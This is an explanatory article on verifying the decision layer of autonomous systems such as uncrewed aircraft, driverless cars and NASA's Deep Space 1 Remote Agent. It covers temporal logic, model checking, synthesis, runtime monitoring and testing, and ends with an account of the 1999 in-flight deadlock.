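# Assuring the decision layer of autonomous systems: why it is hard to verify and what has been tried

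## Layers of control and the ways of checking them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without a person supervising each step. Driverless cars, spacecraft, household robots and uncrewed aircraft are all autonomous to some degree. Most have two layers. The *control layer* consists of feedback controllers, which steer, brake, change thrust or move a joint until the measured motion matches a command. The *decision layer*, or high-level control, determines the command by choosing goals, plans, modes and manoeuvres. Before such a system flies over houses or drives among pedestrians, its makers and regulators want evidence that both layers will behave acceptably. The methods for producing that evidence range from mathematical proof to test flights, and what a good result means depends on the method.

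### An uncrewed aircraft in three layers

On an uncrewed survey aircraft, for example, the autopilot reads heading, airspeed and altitude many times a second and moves the control surfaces to hold a course. Above the autopilot, a program called the executive works through the plan: climb, fly to the first waypoint, start the camera, turn for the next waypoint. The executive gives the autopilot a course and waits for a report that the aircraft has arrived or can't get there.

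Then a fuel pump begins to fail. The old plan no longer works, so the executive calls the planner, which compares the airfields within reach and returns a new destination and route. The executive passes the first leg to the autopilot, which again only has to hold a course. In this aircraft, the autopilot is the control layer, and the executive and planner together are the decision layer.

The layers are usually separated because they work at different speeds. According to the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a single reasoning engine that took in a description of the world and issued every command would be too slow, because slow reasoning about distant goals has to coexist with fast reactions such as avoiding an obstacle. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes a design that at least three groups of roboticists had reached more or less independently,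 with a controller, a sequencer (here called the executive) and a deliberator (the planner). Gat distinguishes the layers by what they store. The controller keeps almost no memory, the sequencer keeps a record of what has happened so far, and the deliberator makes predictions. Those predictions can become outdated because the world may change while the planner is still computing, and the lower layers can change behaviour several times before it finishes.

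Gat also argued that controller code should detect its own failures, because code that never fails is impossible on a real robot. In the aircraft, an autopilot that cannot hold its course must report this, or the executive will continue with a plan that has already stopped working.

Real designs don't always separate the layers cleanly. Gat gave the example of Alfred, a small cylindrical robot that sensed collisions from a rise in motor current. By the time the current rose, mechanical stress had built up in the drive, and the robot had to back away quickly to relieve it. That response ought to have gone in the sequencer, but Gat put it in the controller for speed, and conceded that the lines between layers can be "blurred to accommodate reality". The layers of a driverless car can also be hard to label. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023)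 divide the car's planning among a mission planner that finds the route, a behavioural planner that decides whether to stay in lane or enter an intersection, and a trajectory planner that turns the decision into a path. They add that names and duties vary between implementations. One could reasonably put the trajectory planner in either layer.

Some systems that learn from data keep the layers and use a neural network as the feedback controller. Others have no clear boundary between layers. If one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, the same calculation produces both the choice to overtake and the steering that carries it out, so an analyst has no separate decision-making program to examine.

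### What "correct" means

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Two requirements will serve for the aircraft:

1. The aircraft never enters the airspace inside a certain geofence (a boundary drawn on its map).
2. After any fault report, the aircraft eventually lands.

*Verification* checks whether the system meets its specification. *Validation* checks whether the specification and any model behind it match what people want and reality. Requirement 1 shows why both checks matter. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) discusses an aircraft that is about to crash and can either cross a geofence around unpopulated land or come down in a populated area. It should warn air traffic control and cross the geofence. Software that followed requirement 1 to the letter would pass verification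 but do the wrong thing. The paper therefore divides high-level decisions into those that follow rules, such as the "rules of the air", and those that rest on broader principles when the rules don't cover the situation, which it compares to a pilot's "airmanship".

Nobody can analyse an aircraft in full detail, so verification nearly always involves an *abstraction*, a simplified model that leaves things out. A model of the executive might drop position, wind and fuel and keep only the current mode of flight. A proof then holds only for the model, a point Wongpiromsarn and colleagues make about formal guarantees generally. Much of the difficulty with these guarantees comes from still having to show that the aircraft behaves as the model does.

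Engineers often divide the verification using *assumptions and guarantees*. A component is guaranteed to have a property provided that its surroundings meet stated conditions. For example, the executive might guarantee a landing after every fault, on the assumption that the autopilot can reach whatever airfield the planner picks. A control engineer can then check that assumption separately, using equations of flight that are not in the executive's model. If the assumption fails in flight, the guarantee no longer holds. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow, largely independent of the verification technique.

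### Two requirements in temporal logic

English is too loose for a machine to check. *Temporal logic* is a language for properties over time, and its most common version here, linear temporal logic, describes an endless sequence of states. Each state makes certain basic propositions true or false. The aircraft needs three: *fenced* (it is inside the geofence), *fault* (a fault report has just arrived) and *landed*. Besides the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"), the language has four operators for time:

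- □p, "always p": p is true now and in every later state.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or in at least one later state.
- ○p, "next p": p is true in the next state.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that.

The first requirement then becomes

□ ¬fenced

and the second

□ (fault → ◇ landed).

The □ at the front of the second formula makes the rule apply at every moment of the flight. Without it, the formula would cover only a fault present in the first state. Operators can also nest in other ways. The formula □◇p means that p keeps recurring for ever, and ◇□p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true.

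"Never" formulas express *safety* properties, meaning that something bad never happens, and "eventually" formulas express *liveness* properties, meaning that something good eventually happens. A specification usually needs both. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic controller could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Similarly, the survey aircraft would satisfy both its formulas if it stayed in its hangar and never reported a fault. To rule this out, its makers would have to add a formula such as ◇ *survey_done*. The operator ◇ also sets no deadline, so a landing ten hours after the fault would count.

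### Model checking, on four states

*Model checking* takes a finite-state model and a formula in temporal logic. The program searches every state the model can reach and returns either "yes" or a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the model that breaks the formula. A "yes" covers every possible run of the model, including sequences of events that testers might not think to try, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

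Here is a model of the aircraft's executive, cut down to four states. The aircraft starts in Cruise.

| State | What the aircraft is doing | True propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Following the original plan | none | Cruise, Replan, Landed |
| Replan | Waiting for a new destination after a fault report | *fault* | Divert |
| Divert | Flying to the new destination | none | Replan, Landed |
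| Landed | On the ground | *landed* | Landed |

In this design, every fault leads to a new plan, every new plan leads to a diversion, and a diversion can end in a landing. The question is whether the design satisfies □ (fault → ◇ landed), which means that every fault is eventually followed by a landing.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the standard way to check this requirement. The checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly those sequences that violate the formula. Two states are enough for this formula. In the first, "waiting", the automaton allows any event. When a fault occurs, it may move to the second, "pending", where it can stay only as long as the aircraft does not land. A run of the aircraft violates the requirement exactly when the automaton can stay in "pending" forever.

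Next the checker pairs each of the four aircraft states with each of the two memory states. That makes eight combinations, of which six are reachable from the start. The question about endless time has now become a search through a small graph: is there a reachable combination that includes "pending" and lies on a loop? There is. Replan with "pending" leads to Divert with "pending", and that leads back to Replan with "pending". The checker returns the route into the loop followed by the loop itself:

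Cruise, then Replan, Divert, Replan, Divert, and so on for ever.

An aircraft will never land if, each time it turns for a new airfield, another fault report sends it back to the planner, which picks a different airfield.

The engineer now has a choice. One repair makes the executive commit to the first airfield it receives, which deletes the step from Divert back to Replan. The formula then holds, but the aircraft will also ignore a second fault that puts the airfield out of reach, and this model has no means of representing that danger because it contains no distances or fuel. The other repair leaves the design alone and adds an assumption that fault reports eventually stop:

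◇□ ¬fault → □ (fault → ◇ landed).

This formula passes the check. Someone who knows the sensors would have to judge whether the reports really stop, since a loose wire could produce them for the whole flight.

The "never" requirement needs a simpler search, for any reachable state in which *fenced* is true. A counterexample is a finite path to such a state. On the model above, the checker would report that □ ¬fenced holds, but the result would be worthless because the model doesn't track where the aircraft is, so no state in the table makes *fenced* true.

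Models of real software have many more states, and the number multiplies with each added component. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations. This growth, called state explosion, limits model checking. A variant called program model checking searches the executions of the program itself instead of a separate model, which removes any doubt about whether the model matches the code, but Fisher and colleagues warn that it can be slow and complex.

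### Proof, synthesis, monitoring and trials

*Theorem proving* starts from a mathematical description of the system, the axioms it relies on, and a theorem stating that the requirement holds. A person builds the proof with a program called a proof assistant, which checks each step, and others can run the finished proof again. Because the proof doesn't visit states one at a time, it can deal with infinitely many of them, including the continuous motion of an aircraft. A finished proof covers everything that fits the description and the axioms. A failed attempt is less informative than a failed model check because it produces no counterexample, so the user has to work out from where the proof got stuck whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove.

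In *reactive synthesis*, a program generates the controller from a specification and a set of assumptions about the environment. The specification separates what the environment controls, such as fault reports, from what the system controls, such as its choice of mode. The program treats the two as opponents in a game and returns either a strategy that meets the specification against every move the assumptions permit, or evidence that no such strategy exists. Suppose a specification requires the executive to replan after every fault report and eventually land after every fault, however often faults arrive. The program would report that no controller can comply, because the environment can always send another report. A positive result covers every permitted behaviour of the environment, but its value depends entirely on the specification, because there is no engineer's design to compare it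 with.

*Runtime monitoring* checks a system while it operates. The monitor takes a formula and a stream of time-stamped readings from sensors and software, and repeatedly reports whether the formula is true or false. It needs no model of the whole aircraft. A clean record shows only that the monitor has found no violation so far in the current flight. If a formula requires an event to happen "eventually", it needs a deadline before the monitor can report a breach, because without one the event might still happen. If a single violation would be catastrophic, detecting it is too late, so designers often set the alarm at an earlier limit and have a trusted backup controller take over there.

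*Simulation* runs the system through a set of scenarios in a simulator, records what happens in each run and checks it against some criterion for passing. The simulator can include gusts, sensor noise and the inertia of the airframe, most of which a model checker's model would leave out. But *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams* (2016) points out that a model checker can exhaust the states of its model, while simulation only samples the states of its own. Ten thousand safe runs therefore don't establish that other runs would be safe, and any argument that they would be has to rest on how the engineers chose the scenarios.

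*Physical testing* puts the real system, or part of it, through chosen trials and records measurements and observations. The results come from the machine itself rather than a model, so nobody has to argue that the autopilot under test resembles the real one. However, trials are scarce because they may need volunteers, safety assessments and expensive equipment, and some of the most interesting ones are too dangerous to run. If the survey aircraft lands safely in twenty trials with a fuel pump switched off, the result covers only those landings, with that fault and in that weather.

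## Why decisions are harder to verify than control

A few physical trials can be good evidence about situations that nobody tried, as long as engineers know how the result changes when the conditions change. They often know this about a feedback controller. They seldom know it about the program that chooses the controller's commands, and much of the argument that decisions are harder to verify starts from this difference. The argument has six premises:

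1. Decisions jump at thresholds, so a passed test is weak evidence about nearby inputs.
2. People often can't state in advance which decision is right.
3. The decision layer acts on beliefs, and fallible perception produces them.
4. The environment is open and may contain things the designers never considered.
5. Outcomes depend on the order and timing of events.
6. The software and its surroundings change after verification.

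Several of these difficulties apply to controllers too, and some researchers who verify decision programs argue that a small decision layer is easier to check than the physics around it.

### One inequality for a braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its brakes take 5 m/s off its speed every second. It stops after 20/5 = 4 seconds. Its speed falls steadily from 20 m/s to zero, so the average is 10 m/s, and the car covers 10 × 4 = 40 metres. For any speed v and deceleration a, the same steps give

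stopping distance = (v/a) × (v/2) = v²/2a.

If a stationary obstacle is x metres ahead, the car can stop in time whenever

x ≥ v²/2a.

This inequality covers all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and distance. A car at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop, and a car at 30 m/s needs 90. The inequality also stays true while the car brakes. The spare distance is m = x − v²/2a. During braking, x shrinks at the rate v, and v²/2a shrinks at the rate (v/a) × a, which is also v. So m doesn't change, and a car that starts braking with two metres to spare still has them when it stops.

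This is why engineers can generalize from brake trials to conditions they haven't tested. A car at 20.1 m/s needs 40.4 metres to stop, close to the 40 metres it needs at 20 m/s. Better brakes only shorten the distance, so an engineer who shows that the deceleration never drops below 5 m/s² doesn't need to check higher values separately. In a real car, a half-second delay before the brakes engage adds 10 metres at 20 m/s, and ice that cuts the deceleration to 2 m/s² increases the braking distance to 100 metres. Skidding can make the formula invalid. But many of the complications can be expressed as numbers that an engineer can measure or bound.

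### Neighbouring inputs, opposite decisions

The same car might have to decide whether to stop when a traffic light turns amber. If its rule is to brake when the stop line is at least 40 metres away and otherwise to drive on, it will brake at 40.1 metres and drive through at 39.9. Trials at 60, 50 and 45 metres would all show the car stopping correctly, but they would provide no evidence about what it does at 39.9 metres.

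A tester who can read the rule will try both sides of the threshold, but testing gets harder when several rules interact. Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a decision program with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is a path. If the programmer gives the path rule priority by mistake, the program will follow a path even when it also believes there is an obstacle.

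| Believes there is an obstacle | Believes there is a path | What the program does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither rule applies | Yes |
| Yes | No | Stops | Yes |
| No | Yes | Follows the path | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Follows the path | No |

Testing each rule by itself would miss the mistake. According to Dennis, the errors that model checking finds in such programs typically arise when several things happen at once.

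Controllers also have to switch abruptly. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ruptured fuel line, which calls for changing valves because adjusting the usual settings will not work. The paper treats such switches as the point at which a feedback controller needs a decision-making part. On that view, the first premise is close to a definition of a decision.

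### A million belief states

With two beliefs, a tester can try all four cases. A decision layer with 20 yes-or-no beliefs (the road is clear, the light is red, the battery is low and so on) has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If any combination can follow any other, the number of input sequences over ten steps is

(2²⁰)¹⁰ = 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years.

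The decision layer is harder to verify than the brakes because a program can treat neighbouring combinations of beliefs differently, and a programmer can write a special exception for any of the million. The number of combinations alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since a braking car has infinitely many states. One inequality can cover all of those states because the laws of motion make neighbouring ones behave alike.

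A model checker also doesn't have to try the sequences one by one, because the program's next move depends only on what it has stored and what it believes now. Suppose the program stores only which of eight modes it is in. The checker starts in the first mode, tries all 1,048,576 combinations of beliefs, and notes which modes they lead to. It then does the same from each new mode. It needs to explore each mode only once, because every sequence that arrives there has the same possible continuations. The whole search takes at most 8 × 1,048,576, or about 8.4 million, evaluations of the decision rules, and the result holds for runs of any length. A requirement that needs a two-state automaton, such as "every fault is eventually followed by a landing", at most doubles the work.

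The checker can often group combinations as well. If the car stops whenever it believes there is an obstacle, and no other rule overrides this, the other 19 beliefs make no difference. A single formula can represent all 524,288 combinations that include an obstacle, much as the inequality represents all the speeds. In *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Clarke, one of the founders of the field, credits data structures and search algorithms with making it possible to verify systems with "astronomical numbers of states", but also warns that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case.

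Small additions to a program can greatly increase the number of states a checker must cover. Adding 20 true-or-false beliefs to a program that already has 20 would raise the number of combinations from about a million to about 1.1 trillion. If the original program instead stored its last three sets of beliefs, perhaps to judge whether a pedestrian was approaching, that memory alone could have 2⁶⁰ different contents, or about 10¹⁸. To handle that many states, the checker must group them using regularities in the program, and a program full of exceptions may have too few.

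### When nobody can state the right decision

All of this assumes that the checker has a requirement to check. A controller has an obvious one, because an engineer can compare the commanded speed with the measured speed. For decisions, people often fall back on the word "reasonable". Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very difficult to turn into a set of requirements. Their list of challenges is the consensus of industry, university and government members of a working group at the IEEE, an engineers' professional association. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), reporting on a US workshop series in *Assured Autonomy*, similarly call the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck for verification.

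Decisions are hard to verify even against a numerical target. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car required to have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers can't check a single decision to overtake against that rate, and collecting enough driving data to measure the rate directly would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. For a conventional system, engineers work backwards from the target to the reliability that each sensor, actuator and controller needs. The working group expects this method to need new development for software that interprets scenes and plans ahead. Engineers would also have to verify that meeting the smaller requirements would meet the original target.

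Requirements are especially sparse for situations in which the system can no longer do what its designers wanted. Suppose a monitor detects that the car's deceleration has dropped from 5 to 4 m/s². The formula gives a new stopping distance of 50 metres from 20 m/s, but it doesn't determine whether the car should brake earlier from now on, stop at the roadside, or carry on only in less hazardous conditions. Leahy and colleagues make this point with the example of a failing brake, and describe both identifying and verifying the right fallback as non-trivial. The right fallback might depend on whether the passenger is on the way to a hospital.

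Specifying a controller also takes judgement, such as deciding how hard a car can brake and still be comfortable. Once someone has picked a number, engineers can work on proving that the controller meets it. But a decision layer needs answers for many different situations, and those answers can conflict.

### False beliefs and unfamiliar things

Even a precise rule depends on perception. Leahy and colleagues discuss the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To check it, an engineer has to reason about how the system uses sensor signals to detect a pedestrian, what the program then decides, and how the car carries out the decision. Each step is described in a different way and has its own kind of requirement. Engineers may be able to verify any one step, but the rule concerns the actual pedestrian, so it spans all three. Even if the program decides to stop for every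 pedestrian it detects, the car can still hit one that the camera missed.

Small error rates add up. Suppose that each of the 20 beliefs is right 99.9% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the program is acting on at least one false belief roughly one moment in fifty. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors tend to occur together. Fog, for example, can make several beliefs wrong at once. Controllers also rely on imperfect sensors, but a 1% error in measuring the car's speed at 20 m/s changes its stopping distance by only about 0.8 metres, whereas one false belief can reverse a decision.

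The environment may also contain things about which the program has no beliefs. Leahy and colleagues call a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, because its surroundings are controlled enough for engineers to predict everything it does. Outside the plant there are "unknown unknowns", and nobody can model these without knowing they exist. Topcu and colleagues add that these environments may change abruptly and include adversaries.

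A controller can also meet the unexpected, but an unexpected patch of ice still affects the braking car through the deceleration, which is a quantity in the formula. Someone walking across the road behind a large mirror might match none of the program's 20 beliefs, and then the decision model has no quantity to adjust.

Makers can weaken this premise a good deal by restricting where the system operates. Makers of driverless cars do this by stating an *operational design domain*, which lists the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions the car is designed for. Leahy and colleagues think the idea is useful but note that roads are relatively structured, while the inside of a home varies in different ways. They also want methods that can tell whether a system has left its intended conditions or the model of those conditions was wrong from the start. They say existing monitoring techniques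 were not designed to do this.

### Order, timing and change

A decision can depend on what happened earlier, whereas the braking inequality uses only the current speed and distance. At a junction where the first car to arrive goes first, for instance, the program has to remember which cars were already there. Ten different events can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so a test that includes all ten can still miss the order that causes a failure. This kind of timing problem caused a deadlock aboard the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The driverless van Alice failed at left turns because its layers conflicted with each other.

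Model checking works well for verifying the order of events, but durations can be harder to check. Dennis reports that the property language of one checker for decision programs could not express limits on how long a manoeuvre takes, so the researchers checked timing on a simplified version of the program with a different tool.

A system can also change after it has been verified. When brake pads wear, an engineer can measure the new deceleration and reuse the same inequality. But adding one belief to a decision program doubles the number of combinations of beliefs and may change which of the old rules takes priority. Even if the program stays the same, as Farrell and colleagues note, operating it outside the conditions assumed during verification can invalidate the results. If the program learns from experience, its behaviour can change without anyone editing a rule.

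Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system should determine whether a change has weakened its original verification and, if so, warn its users. It might also run new simulations and update the verification on its own, but someone would then have to verify the part that does the updating. A controller that learns has the same problem, so the sixth premise separates the two layers only when the controller is conventional.

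### The case for an easier decision layer

Dennis and colleagues argue that the feature that causes trouble for testers is also an advantage, because a decision program has a finite set of choices, while the real-world effects of those choices are typically infinite. Dennis adds that such a program rarely uses exact sensor readings, because another component compares the reading with a threshold and passes on a yes or a no. In the amber-light example, the program would receive only the belief "far enough to stop" or its opposite. The checker tries both, so it covers every distance between 39.9 and 40.1 metres. This check does not establish whether the other component uses the right threshold.

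This approach needs a separate decision program with explicit beliefs and goals, known as a *rational agent*. It also changes the requirement. Instead of the usual safety formula, □ ¬bad, Dennis and colleagues check

□ B ¬bad,

where B stands for "the agent believes". The agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. This is a weaker claim about the world, but they can check it without a model of the world, by giving the agent every combination of incoming information. They consider it impossible to verify an autonomous system exhaustively together with its real environment. A guarantee that appeared to do so would rest on assumptions buried in the model, where even the people who built it might overlook them.

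A mathematical result also suggests that the physical side is the hard one. Engineers can describe a car and its controller together as a *hybrid automaton*, which combines discrete modes, such as cruising and braking, with continuous motion inside each mode. The basic safety question is *reachability*, or whether the automaton can ever enter a given set of states, such as those in which the car hits something. This problem is *undecidable* for hybrid automata in general, which means that no algorithm is guaranteed to finish with the correct answer for every hybrid automaton.

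In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) investigated for which automata such an algorithm exists. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same rate. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable. The proof uses a *two-counter machine*, a very simple computer that can carry out any computation by adding one to a counter, subtracting one, or testing whether a counter is zero. Henzinger and colleagues showed how to build an automaton that imitates such a machine and reaches a particular state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

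They did find a useful decidable class, in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds and is reset to a new value whenever those bounds change. One of their examples is a tank whose water level rises by 1 to 3 cm a second or falls by 2 to 4, depending on a valve. To put the tank in the decidable class, a modeller would have to reset the water level every time the valve moved. Real water continues from its current level, as a car's speed does when the driver brakes.

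This result supports the case for the decision layer less strongly than it may seem to. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all hybrid automata, but engineers can still prove properties of particular ones, as the short proof for the braking car shows. Dennis and colleagues mention a theorem prover for hybrid systems that can produce strong and general results, although the proofs take time and require skilled users. The two-counter machine used in the undecidability proof is also discrete, so a decision program whose counters can grow without limit can be just as undecidable as a hybrid automaton. The decision program is easier to check because it is finite, but it must also be small or regular enough to search.

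Dennis and colleagues report that methods based on hybrid automata scale badly as decision-making becomes more complex. To keep a model manageable, its builder often replaces the decision program with a free choice among all its possible outcomes. The analysis may then report a crash that could never happen, because the real program would not have accelerated towards the obstacle. Researchers who check agents keep their models manageable by replacing the physics with arbitrary incoming information.

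### Where the two views meet

An experiment that Dennis describes shows how an easier check can depend on an assumption that is hard to validate. The researchers tested a cruise-control agent with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. They checked that once the agent had believed it was safe to accelerate, it would keep returning to a belief either that accelerating was safe or that the car was braking. With no restrictions on the inputs, the check covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes and 17 seconds. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which cut the search to 1,677 states and the time to 8 minutes and 22 seconds.

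The check took half an hour with four inputs. At that speed, a million states would take nearly five days, although another program or checker might run at a very different rate. This makes it tempting to add assumptions that restrict the inputs. To test the risk, the researchers removed the part of the agent that overrides a driver who accelerates unsafely. The new version failed the check with unrestricted inputs but passed under the assumptions, because the assumed driver never did anything unsafe. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a monitor detected that the assumption had failed. The proof was still valid, but only for drivers who meet the assumption.

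The two views mostly concern different tasks. Checking a small decision model against a written requirement can be easier than checking a vehicle's continuous motion. For decisions, though, it is usually harder to show that the requirement is the right one, that the beliefs are true often enough and that the assumptions hold on the road than it is for something like braking, where an engineer can measure most of what matters. Dennis and Fisher apparently see no contradiction, since they also helped to write the IEEE working group's list of challenges. The list mentions research on verifying "relatively simple decisions, undertaken in well understood systems" but describes decision-making more generally as an area with unsolved problems.

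Leahy and colleagues say it remains difficult to specify and verify the variety of decisions an autonomous system may need to make. Software that plans or diagnoses faults relies on models of the system and its surroundings, so engineers have to verify those models as well as the code. Programmers can measure how much of their code a set of tests exercises, and the working group wants an equivalent measure for models. The group's list of unsolved problems is expert opinion and doesn't measure how often any of them causes a failure.

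The working group is most pessimistic about decisions that involve opaque AI components. These components may be huge and may keep changing, and assumptions about the data they will receive are "very likely" to be wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe a compromise between explicit, rule-based decision-making, which is often easier to verify, and learned decision-making, which typically scales better. The argument that the decision layer is easier to verify therefore depends on that layer being a separate program with beliefs and rules that a checker can read. A large neural network that makes the same choices may not have readable beliefs or rules.

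## Deep Space 1: model checking a spacecraft's executive

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called the Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft it had launched the previous October to test new technologies. The Remote Agent was a decision layer with explicit rules and models, so people could read it and, in principle, check it. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had applied a model checker to part of it. In flight, the Remote Agent stopped working within a day because of the same kind of error that the researchers had already found elsewhere in its code.

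Ground controllers gave the Remote Agent goals instead of timed commands. One goal was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how its three main components divided the work:

- The planner searched for a schedule that met the goals and obeyed a model of the spacecraft. If the schedule included photographs of an asteroid and the camera pointed the wrong way, the model required a turn first.
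- The executive broke each activity in the plan into commands and ran many tasks at once.
- The fault-diagnosis component, called Livingstone, compared the commands with sensor readings, inferred what had failed and suggested repairs.

If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan from the planner. Each component combined a general-purpose reasoning engine with a model of this spacecraft, so a later mission could reuse the reasoning engines and replace the models.

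### Variations on an expected flight

The team relied on testing to qualify the Remote Agent for flight. The most realistic test benches used real flight hardware, ran no faster than real time and were in heavy demand. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The testers therefore started from the two scenarios they expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days, and varied the goals, the timing and severity of faults, and the responses of the flight software. They ran most variations on simple simulators that could skip idle periods and finish the six-day scenario in under an hour. They kept the realistic benches for the expected scenarios and a few checks on the spacecraft's safety. The safety checks were easier to limit because a single command could disable the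 whole experiment.

Accounts of how many bugs this process found differ widely. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report 100 to 200 over 18 months in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports over two years, but these include change requests and a few reminders, and developers often fixed bugs without reporting them. By any of these counts, testing found far more errors than the five the model checker would find.

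Fixing a bug also weakened the evidence from earlier tests, because the team had run those tests on a slightly different program. From January 1999, a board of senior project members reviewed every proposed fix. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and avoid the situations that triggered it.

### The 1997 study

Testing is especially weak for programs that run several tasks at once, because a scheduler switches the processor between tasks at moments the programmer doesn't control. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives the example of two tasks that each read a shared number and write it back with one added. If the number starts at 0 and the tasks run one after the other, the result is 2. If both tasks read the 0 before either writes, the result is 1. The same test can therefore pass on one run and fail on another.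 A model checker controls the order of the steps, so it can try every order.

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, Havelund and colleagues applied the SPIN model checker to the core of the executive, which keeps tasks from interfering with each other. One task may need the camera on while another would turn it off, so each task first records the property it needs, such as "camera on", in a *lock table*. A separate database records which properties hold. A background program called the daemon compares the two, and if a locked property has stopped holding, it interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

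SPIN could not read Lisp, the language the executive was written in, so the researchers had to write a model by hand in SPIN's own language. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and allowed only a small number of tasks and properties. This reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model. The modelling took roughly 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the verification took about one more week. SPIN ran for at most 20 seconds on each version of the model and typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

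The researchers checked two requirements. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second was

□ (*property_broken* → ◇ *tasks_informed*),

which means that whenever a locked property breaks, the tasks that rely on it eventually find out. It has the same form as the survey aircraft's requirement to land after every fault.

The attempt to verify these requirements revealed five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The first requirement failed because the daemon could interrupt a task that was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the task's code against such interruptions, but not the release itself. The Remote Agent's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors and that one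 of the errors revealed a major design flaw.

### An event nobody was waiting for

One of the errors that violated the second requirement was in the daemon. To save processor time, the daemon sleeps until the lock table or the database changes. Each change adds one to a counter and sends a signal that wakes the daemon. A change might arrive while the daemon is still handling the previous one, so before sleeping it compares the counter with the value it last stored. If they differ, it runs its loop again.

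SPIN's counterexample showed how this precaution could fail. With made-up values for the counter, the steps are:

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no conflict.
2. It checks the counter. The stored value is 7 and the current value is 7, so its next instruction is to go to sleep.
3. Before the daemon carries out that instruction, a property breaks. The counter rises to 8 and the signal goes out. The daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has nothing to wake.
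4. The daemon goes to sleep. The stored value is still 7, but the daemon will not look at the counter again until another event wakes it.

If no other event arrives, the tasks that depend on the broken property are never notified. The error occurs only when the change comes after the daemon checks the counter but before it goes to sleep. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting both steps in a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch to another task. Any change then comes either before the check, so the counter shows it, or after the daemon has gone to sleep, so the signal wakes it.

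Random testing is unlikely to hit such a small gap. If the unlucky switch happens once in 10,000 passes through the code, the chance that 3,000 test passes all miss it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The real odds also depend on the processor, the operating system and the other tasks running, so they can differ between a test bench and a spacecraft.

### The flight and the weekend after it

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. California time on 17 May 1999. It made a plan, photographed asteroids, replanned after a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, controllers realized that it had not sent the command to stop the engine. The executive was stuck, although the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. The controllers collected what information they could and ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's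 objectives complete.

By late that afternoon the team had found the cause, a missing critical section. Two tasks in the executive took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. One task checked its counter and found no new signal. Before it could go to sleep, the other task sent the signal and then waited for a reply. The first task had missed the signal, so it went to sleep and never replied. In the 1997 example, any later event would have woken the daemon, but here each task was waiting for an event that only the other could produce, so neither could ever wake, a situation called a *deadlock*.

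More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced the deadlock. According to Bernard and colleagues, the two tasks had passed through the same code thousands of times on the ground without failing. The team wrote a patch, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run. On the Friday, the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the original code and completed the remaining objectives. During this run, a message about the ion engine's state never reached the Remote Agent. The program therefore had the wrong state for the engine, but the error did no harm.

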